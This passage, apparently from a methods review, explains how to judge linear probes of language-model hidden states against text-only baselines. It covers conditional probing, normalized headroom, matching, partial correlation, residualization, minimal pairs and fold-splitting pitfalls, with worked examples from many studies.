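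A feature that amounts to the label doesn't belong in a baseline, because a baseline that contains the label will match any probe. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* usually gives one of its baselines the category that a person assigned to each question. It leaves the category out of the comparison when the probe has to predict whether a question concerns events after the training cutoff, because the category then reveals the answer.

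### Conditional probing

The usual comparison subtracts the baseline's score from the probe's. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Conditional probing* that this can hide what a hidden state adds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a text cue gives the right label for 90% of examples. The hidden state contains enough information to identify the other 10% and label them correctly, but nothing about the labels of the rest. A probe on the hidden state alone gets the 10% right, plus half of the remaining 90% by guessing, for a score of 55%. Subtraction gives 55 − 90 = −35 points. Yet a classifier with both inputs would always be right, which is 10 points better than the cue alone.

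Conditional probing measures those 10 points by training two probes:

gain = score of a probe on [b, h] − score of a probe on [b, 0]

Here b is the baseline's description of the text, h is the hidden state, and [b, h] is their concatenation. In the second probe, zeros replace h.

Hewitt and Liang had suspected that ELMo's first layer looks better than its second for part-of-speech tagging partly because a word's identity is easier to read there. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by using ELMo's context-free word vectors as the baseline. With subtraction, the first layer had 0.20 bits of usable information beyond the word vectors and the second had 0.16. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the first layer's lead disappeared. In RoBERTa, subtraction suggested that later layers lose part-of-speech information, but conditional probing showed that they lose only the part already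 available in the word vectors.

When b describes surface cues, a positive gain shows that the hidden state contains information about the label that the classifier couldn't get from b. That information may be the target concept, a cue that b leaves out, or a combination of cues that a linear classifier can't compute, such as whether exactly one of two words occurs.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

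Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, adds an upper reference point. The floor is the score that a chosen, simple description of the input makes possible. The ceiling is the best score that anyone could get from the full input, and the headroom is the distance between the two. The normalized score is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe that only matches the floor has U = 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has U = 1.

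Two very different raw scores can be similar on this scale. Garg probed scGPT, a model of gene activity, for how much a gene's activity varies between cells, and scored the probe by R², the share of the variation in the target that it predicts. On one dataset the probe scored 0.81, but the floor, which used only how thoroughly the laboratory had measured each cell, was 0.60. On another the probe scored 0.57 and the floor was 0.13. The ceiling was 0.97 for both, so the probe recovered 57% of the headroom in the first dataset and 52% in the second.

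The ceiling also shows a weakness of conditional probing, because the gain from the hidden states can shrink just because the headroom does. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies into one estimate, which requires inferring how much the true effect varies between the studies. Noisier studies contain less information about this variation, and using them reduced the headroom from 0.66 to 0.36. The gain fell from 0.64 to 0.34, which on its own would suggest that the representation had become about half as good, but the share of the headroom recovered only fell from 0.97 to 0.95.

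### Published probes compared with the text

Garg then calculated floors for four well-known claims about language models. For places, truth and user attributes, the floor is the score of a classifier given only counts of words or short character sequences. For the board game Othello, the classifier is given summaries of the moves. All these classifiers learn only from the probe's own training examples. Garg sets the ceiling to 1, which is exact for Othello because the moves determine the board, but is a guess for the other three claims.

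| Probe | Measure | Floor | Probe score | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places worldwide, Llama-2-70B | R² | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Coordinates of places in New York City, Llama-2-70B | R² | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Othello squares as black, white or empty, linear probe | Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello squares as own, opponent's or empty, linear probe | Accuracy | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
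| Truth, trained on number comparisons and tested on translations | Accuracy | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| User's gender | Accuracy | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| User's education | Accuracy | 0.97 | 0.96 | −0.24 |

In Othello, a move can turn over discs that are already on the board, so the color of a disc depends on later moves. Garg's floor uses which player placed each disc and how long ago, but never works out which discs have been turned over. It is right about 80% of squares, while the linear probe for black and white is right about 74%:

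U = (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30

The comparison isn't quite fair to the linear probe, because the floor comes from a nonlinear classifier. When Garg used linear classifiers for both, the floor was 0.76 and U was only −0.07. Conditional probing gave a gain of −0.001. By both measures, the hidden states give a linear probe for black and white no usable information beyond disc placement.

This doesn't mean that the model lacks a representation of the board, because a linear probe with the labels "own" and "opponent's" recovers 92% of the headroom in the same model. To turn these labels into black and white, a classifier has to reverse them whenever the other color is to move, and a linear probe can't do that. A score below the floor can therefore reflect the choice of labels and probe. Whether a score falls below the floor also depends on what the floor includes. When Garg's floor used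 only the move number and the square's position, it was 0.62, and the black-and-white probe recovered 33% of the headroom.

The truth probes come from *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), in which Marks and Tegmark reported that truth lies along a linear direction in the hidden states. On most of their datasets, the wording of a statement predicts its truth little better than chance. But on the two datasets of number comparisons, a text-only baseline scores 0.99 for "larger than" and 0.97 for "smaller than". A classifier that uses pairs of adjacent words could learn that "than ninety" usually ends a false "larger than" statement and "than fifty" a true one. This is in effect a way of comparing the numbers, so the labels aren't wrong, but a probe that scores well on these two datasets may not predict the truth of other statements.

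The transfer results are better evidence. Marks and Tegmark trained a probe on both kinds of number comparison and tested it on statements that translate Spanish words into English. A text classifier trained and tested in the same way is at chance, while the probe is right 97% of the time:

U = (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94

Word cues from the number comparisons therefore can't explain the result, but more abstract confounds still could. For example, a correct translation may also be more probable text than an incorrect one, and the text classifier can't detect this.

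The word cue reverses when training uses only "larger than" statements and testing uses "smaller than" statements. The floor is 0.00 because every wording that marks a true statement in one dataset marks a false one in the other. The probe on Llama-2-13B scored 0.07, much as if it had learned the same cue, and the probe on Llama-2-70B scored 0.55. When the floor is far below chance, Garg compares the raw scores instead of calculating U.

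In 2024, Chen and colleagues trained the user-attribute probes to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat's hidden states. The probes' accuracies range from 0.94 to 0.98, but a classifier that uses only the wording of the conversation gets 0.92 to 0.98, and each probe falls within the 95% interval of that baseline. The probes' accuracies therefore don't by themselves show that the model represents these attributes. Because the baseline is already close to perfect accuracy, a difference of one or two percentage points between probe and baseline produces a large value of U, so the table's U values for these probes are nearly meaningless.

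Some of these cues come from the chatbots that wrote the conversations. When Garg trained the text classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on ones written by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90 on the three attributes available for this test.

### How a weak baseline misleads

A text-only baseline's score depends on the classifier and its training data. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a TF-IDF classifier for toxic text had an AUROC of 0.836 with 500 labelled examples and 0.904 with about 5,000. A probe with an AUROC of 0.87 would score above the first result but below the second. Probes often need fewer examples than classifiers based on word counts because the language model has already learned which words are related, so a small dataset can make the text look less informative than it is.

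Static word vectors can reveal lexical cues that a keyword search would miss. Each word has one fixed vector, computed from the words that occur near it in a large collection of text. Because "grief" and "mourning" have similar vectors, a classifier that has learned about one can recognize the other. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, averaged such vectors over each text and repeated four published analyses. One used stories in which a character feels an emotion that the writer was told never to name. The static vectors identified each of twelve emotions with an average AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88, depending on the type of vector, so keeping the emotion word out of the stories had not removed the lexical cue.

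For places, averaged word vectors predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, similar to Garg's floor and well below the 0.88 to 0.91 of the Llama-2 probes. Vectors trained for individual Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places that share a name, did as well as hidden states from the smaller model Pythia-2.8B. Unlike a word count, these vectors contain knowledge from all of Wikipedia. A probe that only matches a word count may be using words in the input that reveal the label, whereas one that matches the article vectors may be using knowledge about the place. Matching the article vectors doesn't show that the model had to process the text in context to get that knowledge.

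Texts whose wording points to the wrong answer make a harder comparison. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probes for the capabilities a request requires and includes 220 requests with misleading wording. On these, probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right 79% of the time. Two classifiers, one using short word sequences and the other using sentence embeddings (a single vector from a separate model), were each right about 62% of the time. The 17-point margin is more convincing than it would be on ordinary requests, because the known cues work against the correct answer.

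The ceiling can also be wrong. *How Much is Left?* (2026) predicts how many tokens Llama 3.1 8B will write in answer to a mathematics problem. Predictions from surface features of the prompt are off by an average of 50.5 tokens, and the probe's are off by 42.3. Perfect prediction is impossible because the length of an answer differs by an average of 34.8 tokens from the median length of the model's other answers to the same prompt. If 34.8 is taken as the lowest possible error, Garg's formula gives the probe (50.5 − 42.3) / (50.5 − 34.8), or 52% of the headroom, compared with 16% if the lowest possible error is taken to be zero.

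### When the probe only matches the baseline

When the label can be read directly from the text, a probe can't outperform a text-only classifier, even if it reads the target concept perfectly. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) gives an extreme example in a model that works with numbers in base 8. Probes perfectly decode a number's remainder after division by 8, but in base 8 this remainder is the last digit. Classifiers given the raw digits or the hidden states of an untrained network also get everything right. The perfect probe score is therefore no evidence either way about whether the model learned anything about remainders during training.

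The same applies to the user-attribute probes. Chatbots played the users in those conversations to display a particular age or education, so the users' words reveal the attribute by design. Garg therefore doesn't conclude that Llama-2-Chat has no model of its user. Testing whether it has one would require conversations in which a simple classifier can't predict the attribute from the user's words.

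A probe that beats the floor may still depend partly on the cue, as Klein's mixed score did. To reduce that dependence, researchers have to weaken the link between the cue and the label.

### Matching

Matching selects examples so that a cue is equally common in every class. Namjoo and colleagues pruned TruthfulQA for the same purpose, deleting the pairs that leak most. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) showed how much confounding can remain after matching on one cue. They probed 16 models for the number of times a given letter occurs in a word.

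The original data contained similar numbers of words for each count of the letter in question. A word needs to be fairly long to contain the same letter three times, so length alone predicted the count with an accuracy of 0.439, compared with 0.311 for always giving the most common answer. Probes on only 2 of the 16 models beat a baseline that used the word's length, which letters it contains and the letter being counted.

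Acharya and colleagues then rebuilt the data with equal numbers of examples for every combination of length and count, so length no longer helped predict the count. The baseline still reached 0.61 because two other cues remained. The letter in the question predicted the count with an accuracy of 0.46, because about half of the questions with the answer "three" asked about the letter "e". The number of letters in the word that were repeats of earlier ones predicted it with an accuracy of 0.59, because a letter can occur only once in a word with no repeats.

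The final version used only words with exactly two repeated letters, and the letter in question was always one that occurred with every count at that word length. Length, repetition and the letter then predicted the count no better than always guessing the most common answer. The baseline fell to 0.404, and probes on 14 of the 16 models beat it when the prompt included three worked examples. The baseline's 0.404 came from the set of letters in the word, a cue that remained.

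Acharya and colleagues could choose freely among thousands of words, which gave them more control over their data than most researchers have, but they still needed three attempts. Their final dataset reuses 405 words in 792 examples. With full sentences or mathematics problems, matching on several cues would usually leave far fewer examples. Matching can also exclude the kinds of text in which the concept and the cue naturally occur together.

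### Partial correlation

Researchers can also keep all the data and correct for the cue statistically. If r(x, y) is the correlation between a predictor x and a target y, the partial correlation given a cue z is

r(x, y | z) = [r(x, y) − r(x, z) r(y, z)] / √([1 − r(x, z)²] [1 − r(y, z)²])

The numerator of the partial correlation subtracts the correlation that would arise if x and y were related only through z. For example, if z is length and both x and y correlate with it at 0.81, length alone would produce a correlation of 0.81 × 0.81 ≈ 0.66 between them. An observed correlation of 0.66 would give a partial correlation of about zero.

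Li, Wu and Cui (2026), in *Verifiable but Not Predictable*, used this method to study how many propositions, or units of meaning, a sentence contains. They compared predictions with human counts for 539 Wikipedia sentences. The predictions came from probes on sentence embeddings from three models and from two rule-based counters that used grammar. The table gives rank correlations, except in the last column, which shows how often each method correctly picked which of two equally long sentences contains more propositions. Guessing would give 50%.

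| Predictor | Correlation with human count | Partial correlation, given length | Correct for sentences of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 0.810 | −0.042 | Undefined |
| Counter based on parts of speech | 0.659 | −0.179 | 41.6% |
| Counter based on verbs and event nouns | 0.570 | −0.064 | 48.3% |
| Probe, MiniLM | 0.827 | 0.490 | 69.8% |
| Probe, Qwen3 0.6B | 0.768 | 0.399 | 66.9% |
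| Probe, Qwen3 4B | 0.789 | 0.455 | 71.0% |

The number of tokens has a higher ordinary correlation with the human counts than two of the three probes, and that correlation exceeds the 0.735 agreement between human annotators. Its partial correlation had to be close to zero, because the control variable is length and the number of tokens is itself a measure of length. The failure of the two grammatical counters is more surprising, because they seem to measure meaning. Once length is known, neither predicts a higher human count, while all three probes do.

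Comparing equally long sentences is a useful check on the partial correlation, which removes only a linear relationship (here between ranks). If length affected the human count in some other way, part of its effect could remain after the correction. But length can't help order two sentences with the same number of tokens.

### Subtracting a cue from the hidden states

Residualization, which Kamiński and colleagues used to subtract word weights, applies the same idea to the probe's input. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) probes for whether a model's program will be correct before the model writes it, and subtracts a straight-line estimate of prompt length's effect from each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state. Prompt length alone predicts correctness better than chance, so the paper also uses it as a baseline that the residualized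 probe has to beat. A probe that beats this baseline could still depend on the difficulty of the programming task, since prompt length is at best a rough measure of difficulty.

Subtracting a straight-line fit on prompt length may also leave some of the cue behind. Suppose one number in the hidden state is 1 for prompts longer than 200 tokens and 0 for shorter ones. The fitted line rises gradually with length, so part of the jump at 200 tokens remains after the subtraction, and a probe can use it. Residualizing on separate indicators for several ranges of length would remove more.

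The fit should use only the training examples. Li and colleagues retracted a pilot experiment in which they had rescaled the embeddings using the same 48 sentences on which they evaluated the probe. Because the embeddings had many more dimensions than there were sentences, this let the predictions approach the labels. In the pilot, a newer embedding model had seemed far better than MiniLM, with a partial correlation of 0.58 versus 0.14. In the full study, MiniLM had the highest partial correlation of the three models.

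Even with a perfect fit, subtraction also removes whatever part of the target concept varies with the cue.

### Reasoning types that match their sources

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues examined the claim that language models represent different types of reasoning separately in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (June 2026). They gave Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three benchmarks. They used LogiQA 2.0 for deduction (drawing necessary conclusions), ARC-Challenge for induction (generalizing from examples) and αNLI for abduction (choosing the best explanation). At layer 32, a linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. Another probe identified the benchmark, also with 100% accuracy.

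The benchmarks differ in layout as well as in reasoning. For example, αNLI offers two answers and the others offer four. A classifier given only the number of options should therefore identify every αNLI question and guess correctly on half of the rest, for an accuracy of 66.7%. Sahoo and colleagues report 33.3% for this classifier, which is what it would get by ignoring the number of options. With only the two four-option benchmarks, the probe on hidden states was still almost perfect, so it did not rely on the number of options alone.

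Sahoo and colleagues then residualized the hidden states on question source, number of options and response length. The probe's accuracy fell from 100% to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. They conclude that layout and other benchmark features explain the entire separation, leaving nothing specific to reasoning.

The accuracy would have fallen to chance whatever the hidden states contained. Let μ(s) be the mean hidden state of the questions from source s. Residualizing on source alone replaces each hidden state h with

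r = h − μ(s)

so the residuals from each source average zero. Every deductive question comes from LogiQA and every LogiQA question is labelled deductive, and the other two types match their sources in the same way. The residuals for each type of reasoning therefore also average zero. Adding the number of options and the length of the response to the regression doesn't change this, because least-squares residuals still average zero within each source.

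Belrose and colleagues proved in *LEACE* (2023) that a linear probe can't separate classes with equal means. A linear probe outputs w·r + b, so its average output over a class is w·(mean of r) + b. If the mean is zero in every class, the average output is b in every class. Logistic loss is convex, so the average loss over a class is at least as large as the loss at the average output. The probe therefore can't do better than ignoring the hidden state and outputting b for every question. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that a logistic probe fitted to such data gives every example the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5 on those data. Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, which shrinks the fitted effects slightly, so their class means would be close to zero but not exactly zero.

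Suppose one number in the hidden state is 4, 5 and 6 for three LogiQA questions and 9, 10 and 11 for three ARC questions. Subtracting each dataset's mean, 5 for LogiQA and 10 for ARC, leaves −1, 0 and 1 for both. This removes the gap between the datasets whether it came from layout or from a perfect representation of reasoning type.

These data therefore can't show whether Qwen3-14B represents types of reasoning. The probe could have reached its original accuracy of 100% by identifying the benchmark. Its fall to chance doesn't rule out such a representation, because including the source in the residualization may have removed genuine signal, as Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest residualizing only on the number of options and response length, but a probe that still succeeded could be relying on vocabulary or subject matter, which would also differ between the benchmarks.

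Sahoo and colleagues also compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three types, and the closest description matched the intended type in 42.5% of cases. They take this as a sign that the model reasons in much the same way for all three types, although the figure is above the 33.3% expected by chance and the measure is crude. In another test, they added the difference between two class means to the hidden states while the model worked on at most 15 questions it had previously got wrong. The model then answered correctly in 40.0% of cases, compared with an average of 31.7% for random directions, and 5 of the 20 random directions did at least as well. With so few questions, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

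### How much overlap removal can tolerate

The reasoning study is the limiting case of a general rule, which a simple model makes precise. Suppose that one number in the hidden state is

h = αT + βC + noise

where T is 1 if the target concept is present and 0 otherwise, C does the same for the cue, and the noise is unrelated to both. Suppose also that both values of T and of C are equally common, and that T and C agree in a share q of the examples. Before any removal, the difference between the class means is

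α + (2q − 1)β

which mixes the concept with the cue unless q is 0.5. Subtracting the mean of h for each value of the cue eliminates β, and the difference becomes

4q(1 − q)α

The table shows how much of the concept's own effect, α, survives.

| Cue agrees with label | Exceptions among 1,000 examples | Share of α that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 100% |
| 75% | 250 | 75% |
| 90% | 100 | 36% |
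| 99% | 10 | 4% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% |

All the evidence that separates the concept from the cue comes from exceptions to their correlation, such as short answerable questions in a dataset where answerable questions are usually long. Statistical removal of the cue works only if the dataset already contains such exceptions. The residualized SelfAware probes of Kamiński and colleagues could stay above chance because the word weights didn't predict the label perfectly.

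If a probe still works after removal, the hidden state contains something besides the cue, provided that the researcher measured the cue accurately and also removed its nonlinear effects. A fall to chance is harder to interpret because it depends on how often the cue and the concept agree. At 75% agreement, it would be evidence that the hidden state doesn't encode the concept, because three quarters of the concept's effect should have remained. At 99% agreement, what remains of a real but modest effect could be too small to distinguish from noise, and at 100%, removing the cue also removes any effect of the concept.

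A classifier may rely on a surface cue even when some of its training examples don't follow it. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, put negative film reviews in capital letters and positive ones in lower case, and left a chosen share of the training reviews unchanged. With 10% unchanged, Llama 3.2 1B did 14.4 points worse on ordinary reviews than on reviews that had the cue. With 1% unchanged, its accuracy on ordinary reviews was 49.0%, compared with 93.2% after training without the cue. Singh retrained the language models themselves, so these figures may not carry over to probes. A probing study can check for reliance on a cue by reporting how many examples break the link between cue and label, and how well the probe does on those examples alone.

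## Minimal pairs and crossed edits

A minimal pair is two inputs that differ by one small edit, which changes the label. The inputs share their subject, source, layout and most of their words, so a probe can't use any of these to tell them apart. A minimal pair controls for everything its members share, including cues nobody has thought of, whereas matching and residualization work only for cues that a researcher has named and measured.

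Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, proves that a classifier that receives only information common to both members of a pair can't exceed 0.5 accuracy over all pairs. It must give both members the same label, and since the correct labels are opposite, it gets at most one of them right. *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (2026) has a matching result for ranking. Any score computed only from the shared information is the same for both members, and a tie counts as half.

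The proof doesn't cover the edit itself, because the two members of a pair always differ there. If a probe correctly ranks the members of unseen pairs, something in the hidden state changes consistently with the edit across pairs. That could be the target concept or a trace of the editing.

### Crossed edits in the pens example

Changing "3 boxes" to "some boxes" makes the pens problem unanswerable and also removes a digit. A probe that detects answerability and a probe that counts digits would both score the original higher, no matter how many pairs of this kind are tested. Distinguishing the two probes requires edits that change the digits but not the answerability, or the reverse.

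The table shows how five edits would affect the scores of three idealized probes. The full problem is "Ana has 3 boxes with 4 pens each. How many pens?"

| Edit | Change in wording | Counts digits | Counts numbers in digits or words | Reads answerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a needed number | "3 boxes" becomes "some boxes" | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Delete an irrelevant number | "2 brothers and 3 boxes" becomes "brothers and 3 boxes" | Falls | Falls | No change |
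| Spell a number as a word | "3 boxes" becomes "three boxes" | Falls | No change | No change |
| Add an irrelevant number to an unanswerable problem | "some boxes" becomes "2 brothers and some boxes" | Rises | Rises | No change |
| Keep the numbers but change what one refers to | "4 pens each" becomes "4 labels each" | No change | No change | Falls |

A probe that counts digits and a probe that detects whether a question is answerable respond the same way only when the edit deletes a needed number. Spelling out a number exposes a probe that counts only digits, but not one that also counts number words, so edits to irrelevant numbers are needed to expose the second kind.

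The same edits can measure how much a probe relies on each property. Suppose its score is T + 0.5n, a variant of Klein's mixed score, where T is 1 if the problem is answerable and 0 otherwise, and n is the number of digits. Deleting a needed number lowers the score by 1.5, deleting an irrelevant number lowers it by 0.5, and changing "pens" to "labels" lowers it by 1. A researcher with only the ordinary minimal pair would see the drop of 1.5 but couldn't tell how much of it came from answerability and how much from digits.

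Four versions of the problem are enough for a crossed design, in which each number of digits occurs equally often with each label.

| Version | Answerable | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ana has 3 boxes with 4 pens each | Yes | 2 |
| Ana has three boxes with 4 pens each | Yes | 1 |
| Ana has some boxes with 4 pens each | No | 1 |
| Ana has 2 brothers and some boxes with 4 pens each | No | 2 |

Across these four versions, the number of digits has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, but a probe that also counts number words would get 0.75, because the only version with a single number is unanswerable. The word "some" is an even better cue, since it occurs in both unanswerable versions and in neither answerable one. Adding "Ana has some friends and 3 boxes with 4 pens each" would weaken the link between "some" and unanswerability. However, each further yes-or-no cue doubles the number of versions, so crossing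 answerability with digits, vague words and length takes 16.

Bertolazzi and colleagues apply the same principle in syllogisms that cross validity with the truth of the conclusion, and Devbunova applies it in prompts that vary layout separately from context.

### Deleting essential and redundant examples

Nobody appears to have published a probing study of answerability with edits like these, but a study of linguistic puzzles is a good model for one. *Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) used 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle contains examples (16 on average) in an unfamiliar language with English translations, and the solver has to translate new ones. The examples are supposed to contain everything the solver needs.

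Deleting an example from a puzzle can make some questions unanswerable or have no effect, depending on the example. In a puzzle about Pali, only one example contains the word *hoti* ("is"), and two questions can't be answered without it. In a puzzle about Abawiri, the example that means "the child's earth" is redundant because other examples contain both of its words and show the same grammar. Each deletion removes one example, so the number of examples left can't distinguish a solvable puzzle from an unsolvable one.

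Majmudar and Filatova identify essential examples with a count they call the Question Damage Score:

D(j) = number of questions that need a word found in example j and in no other example

In 46 of the 53 puzzles, at least one example has a score above zero. In the other seven, no single deletion removes a word needed for a question. A probing study could make two copies of each of the 46 puzzles, deleting an essential example from one and an equally long redundant example from the other. Majmudar and Filatova instead compare the most damaging deletion with a random one, which may also remove something essential.

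They tested whether three language models would decline to answer, and did not train probes. The models rarely declined, and often answered correctly even without an essential example. Some may have already learned the language, or inferred the missing word from related forms in other examples. The score doesn't count these forms because it compares whole words. In either case, the model could still answer the question, and a probe that correctly detected this would be marked wrong.

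The score also creates a new surface cue. Because it depends on matching words, a short program could recognize many of the unanswerable questions by finding a word that the remaining examples lack. A probe might do the same without representing whether the puzzle can be solved. A study would also need solvable questions that contain a word missing from the examples, such as one whose meaning follows from its parts.

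*StrictPRMBench* (2026) applies a similar design to written reasoning. It compares deletions of necessary steps with deletions of steps whose removal leaves no gap in the argument, matched on difficulty, position and length. But the matched deletions usually come from different questions, so they can still be told apart by subject matter. Deleting both kinds of step from the same solution would avoid this.

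### Keeping pairs together when splitting the data

Both members of a pair have to be on the same side of the split between training and test data, or the words they share will count toward the wrong label. A simplified word-based classifier shows how strong this effect can be. Let it score a test text x by

s(x) = Σ yᵢ (x · xᵢ)

where the sum runs over the training texts xᵢ, yᵢ is 1 for an answerable text and −1 for an unanswerable one, and x · xᵢ measures how many words the texts share. Suppose this overlap is about 1 for the two members of a pair and about 0 for texts from different pairs. If the partner of x is in the training set, an answerable x scores −1 and an unanswerable x scores 1. If the partner is not in the training set, x scores 0.

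In five-fold cross-validation, researchers divide the data into five folds and test on each one after training on the other four. If they assign texts to folds at random, the partner of a test text is in the training set four times out of five. An answerable text then never scores higher than an unanswerable one. The two tie only if neither has a partner in the training set, which happens in 1/5 × 1/5 = 4% of comparisons. With ties counted as half, the AUROC is 0.02. If researchers instead keep each pair in the same fold, every text scores 0 and the AUROC is 0.5.

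This could explain why the TF-IDF classifier that Kamiński and colleagues ran on SUM had an AUROC of only 0.24. With their 568 texts, an uninformative classifier's AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.024. Their result is more than ten standard errors below 0.5, so chance is not a plausible explanation. They kept all the turns of a conversation in one fold for their dialogue data, but they do not mention any such grouping for SUM. The real score would be higher than 0.02 because different problems share some words and the edits may leave cues that help the classifier.

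Their result on MuSiQue fits the explanation less well. Each MuSiQue question occurs once with passages that contain the answer and once with a key paragraph replaced by a similar one that lacks it. These are also pairs, but TF-IDF scored 0.48, close to chance. Replacing a paragraph changes many more words than a typical edit in SUM, so the two versions are less alike and splitting them has less effect. The replacement paragraphs could also contain cues that raise the score. If so, 0.48 would be the net result of two opposing effects, not evidence that the wording is uninformative. Repeating both tests with the pairs kept together would settle this.

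Probes on hidden states did far better on the same data. Their average AUROC within datasets was 0.94 to 0.98, depending on the model. They led TF-IDF by 44 to 72 points on the mathematics and reading datasets, which implies a score of at least about 0.92 on MuSiQue and at most 0.96 on SUM. On an additional model that Kamiński and colleagues used to reproduce earlier work, the probe scored 0.871 on SUM. The 72-point lead on SUM is misleading, though, because a text classifier that found no cue would score 0.5 if the pairs were kept together, and a probe at 0.96 would then lead it by 46 points.

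A crossed design can go wrong in the same way even if the texts share no words. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this for brain imaging. The four versions of the pens problem show how it happens. Suppose a classifier sees only the number of digits and trains on three versions at a time. When the version with "3 boxes" is held out, the remaining answerable version has one digit, and the unanswerable versions have one and two. The classifier learns that more digits mean "unanswerable", so it mislabels the held-out version, which is answerable but has two digits. It makes the corresponding mistake on each of the other three, so its accuracy is 0% even though digits and answerability are unrelated in the full set.

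Keeping the whole family in one fold prevents this. Görgen and colleagues also recommend running the entire analysis on a suspected cue alone. For the pens problem, running it on the number of digits should give 50% accuracy, and any other result would reveal a faulty split before anyone trains a probe on hidden states.

When related examples have the same label, separating them across folds raises the score instead. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) illustrates this with scans of both eyes of 200 patients. Accuracy was 95.0% when a patient's eyes could be in different folds and 81.5% when they had to be in the same one. Researchers usually look for this kind of inflation, so they are more likely to overlook a faulty split that lowers a text baseline's score, which also makes the probe look better by comparison.

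### Ten copies of a question

Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, used minimal pairs to test whether the hidden state at the last token of a prompt contains a simple piece of information, a digit copied from the question. Merin turned 77 arithmetic word problems into 137 families of ten copies each. The copies in a family differed only in the last digit of one number. Probes then had to identify that digit from the hidden state, on kinds of problem they had not seen in training.

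The standard probe received each hidden state as it was. For the other, which Merin calls the minimal-pair probe, the average of the family was first subtracted:

h′ = h − (average of h over the ten copies)

What the ten copies share cancels out, leaving only the effect of the digit. The table gives accuracies for two models that run their layers repeatedly and two ordinary ones. Ranges cover the layers or repetitions tested, and random guessing would score 0.10.

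| Model | Standard probe | Minimal-pair probe | Standard probe, larger training set | Minimal-pair probe, same test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 0.15–0.23 | 0.92–0.97 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| Ouro 2.6B | 0.14–0.17 | 0.72–0.92 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.12–0.14 | 0.75–0.98 | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.13–0.27 | 0.58–0.99 | 0.52 | 0.86 |

The larger training sets contained 5,249 questions for Ouro 1.4B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, and 45,249 for the other two. Even the best standard probe was right only about half the time. The digit has a small effect on the last hidden state, and differences between questions hide it. On prompts that differ only in their numbers, such as bare additions, a standard probe read both numbers with an accuracy of 0.96 to 1.00.

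A standard probe can therefore fail even when the information is present, so its failure is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent that information. The minimal-pair probe avoids this problem, but it needs all ten copies of a question, so it can't read the digit from a single new prompt.

Merin also found that, in Ouro 1.4B, a minimal-pair probe trained on numbers the problem needs could decode a number in an added, irrelevant sentence with an accuracy of 0.78 to 0.97. Another probe could decode a color word in that sentence almost perfectly. Every token that Merin varied could be decoded at the end of the prompt, whether or not it mattered to the answer.

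This is a serious problem for minimal pairs. If a color word in an irrelevant sentence leaves a trace, replacing "3" with "some" probably does too. The trace may be too small for a standard probe trained on varied problems to use, but subtracting what the two versions share removes the variation that would otherwise hide it. A probe that compares the members of a pair may therefore find this surface cue more easily. However, Merin changed which digit occurred, not whether there was one, so the experiment doesn't measure how easily a probe can detect that a number is missing.

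A probe can seem to find a calculated value when it is only combining copies of the inputs. Merin examined problems in which a person has *a* stickers, gets *b* more and then uses *c*. The model gives the answer, *a* + *b* − *c*, without writing the intermediate value *a* + *b*. Merin compared these with problems in which someone else takes *b* of the person's stickers instead, so the intermediate value is *a* − *b*. This crossed edit changes the calculation but not the numbers.

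Merin removed copies of the three numbers and the answer's final digit from Ouro 1.4B's hidden states, then measured how much of the remaining variation a + b and a − b each explained. In the addition problems, a + b explained 0.6% and a − b explained 0.4%. In the subtraction problems, they explained 0.1% and 0.8%. The value that matched the operation explained more in both cases, which would not happen with a fixed mixture of the numbers, but the effect was small. The signal also can't be distinguished from the final answer with c added back, so it doesn't establish that the model calculated a + b first.

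Merin originally compared the accuracies of probes for a + b and a − b. This comparison failed on a problem where the model certainly uses the intermediate value, because probes could decode almost any function of the two numbers. They decoded even random functions of the pair with an accuracy of 0.99 to 1.00. A probe can therefore be highly accurate for a calculated value just because it has access to the inputs.

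### Swapping roles

Some minimal pairs, such as "The doctor treated the nurse" and "The nurse treated the doctor", contain exactly the same words, so a bag-of-words classifier can't separate them. Word order is still a cue to who treats whom, because the person mentioned first gives the treatment in both sentences. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, removed this cue by crossing role with position. They also used passive sentences such as "The nurse was treated by the doctor", so each person occurs equally often in each position and each role.

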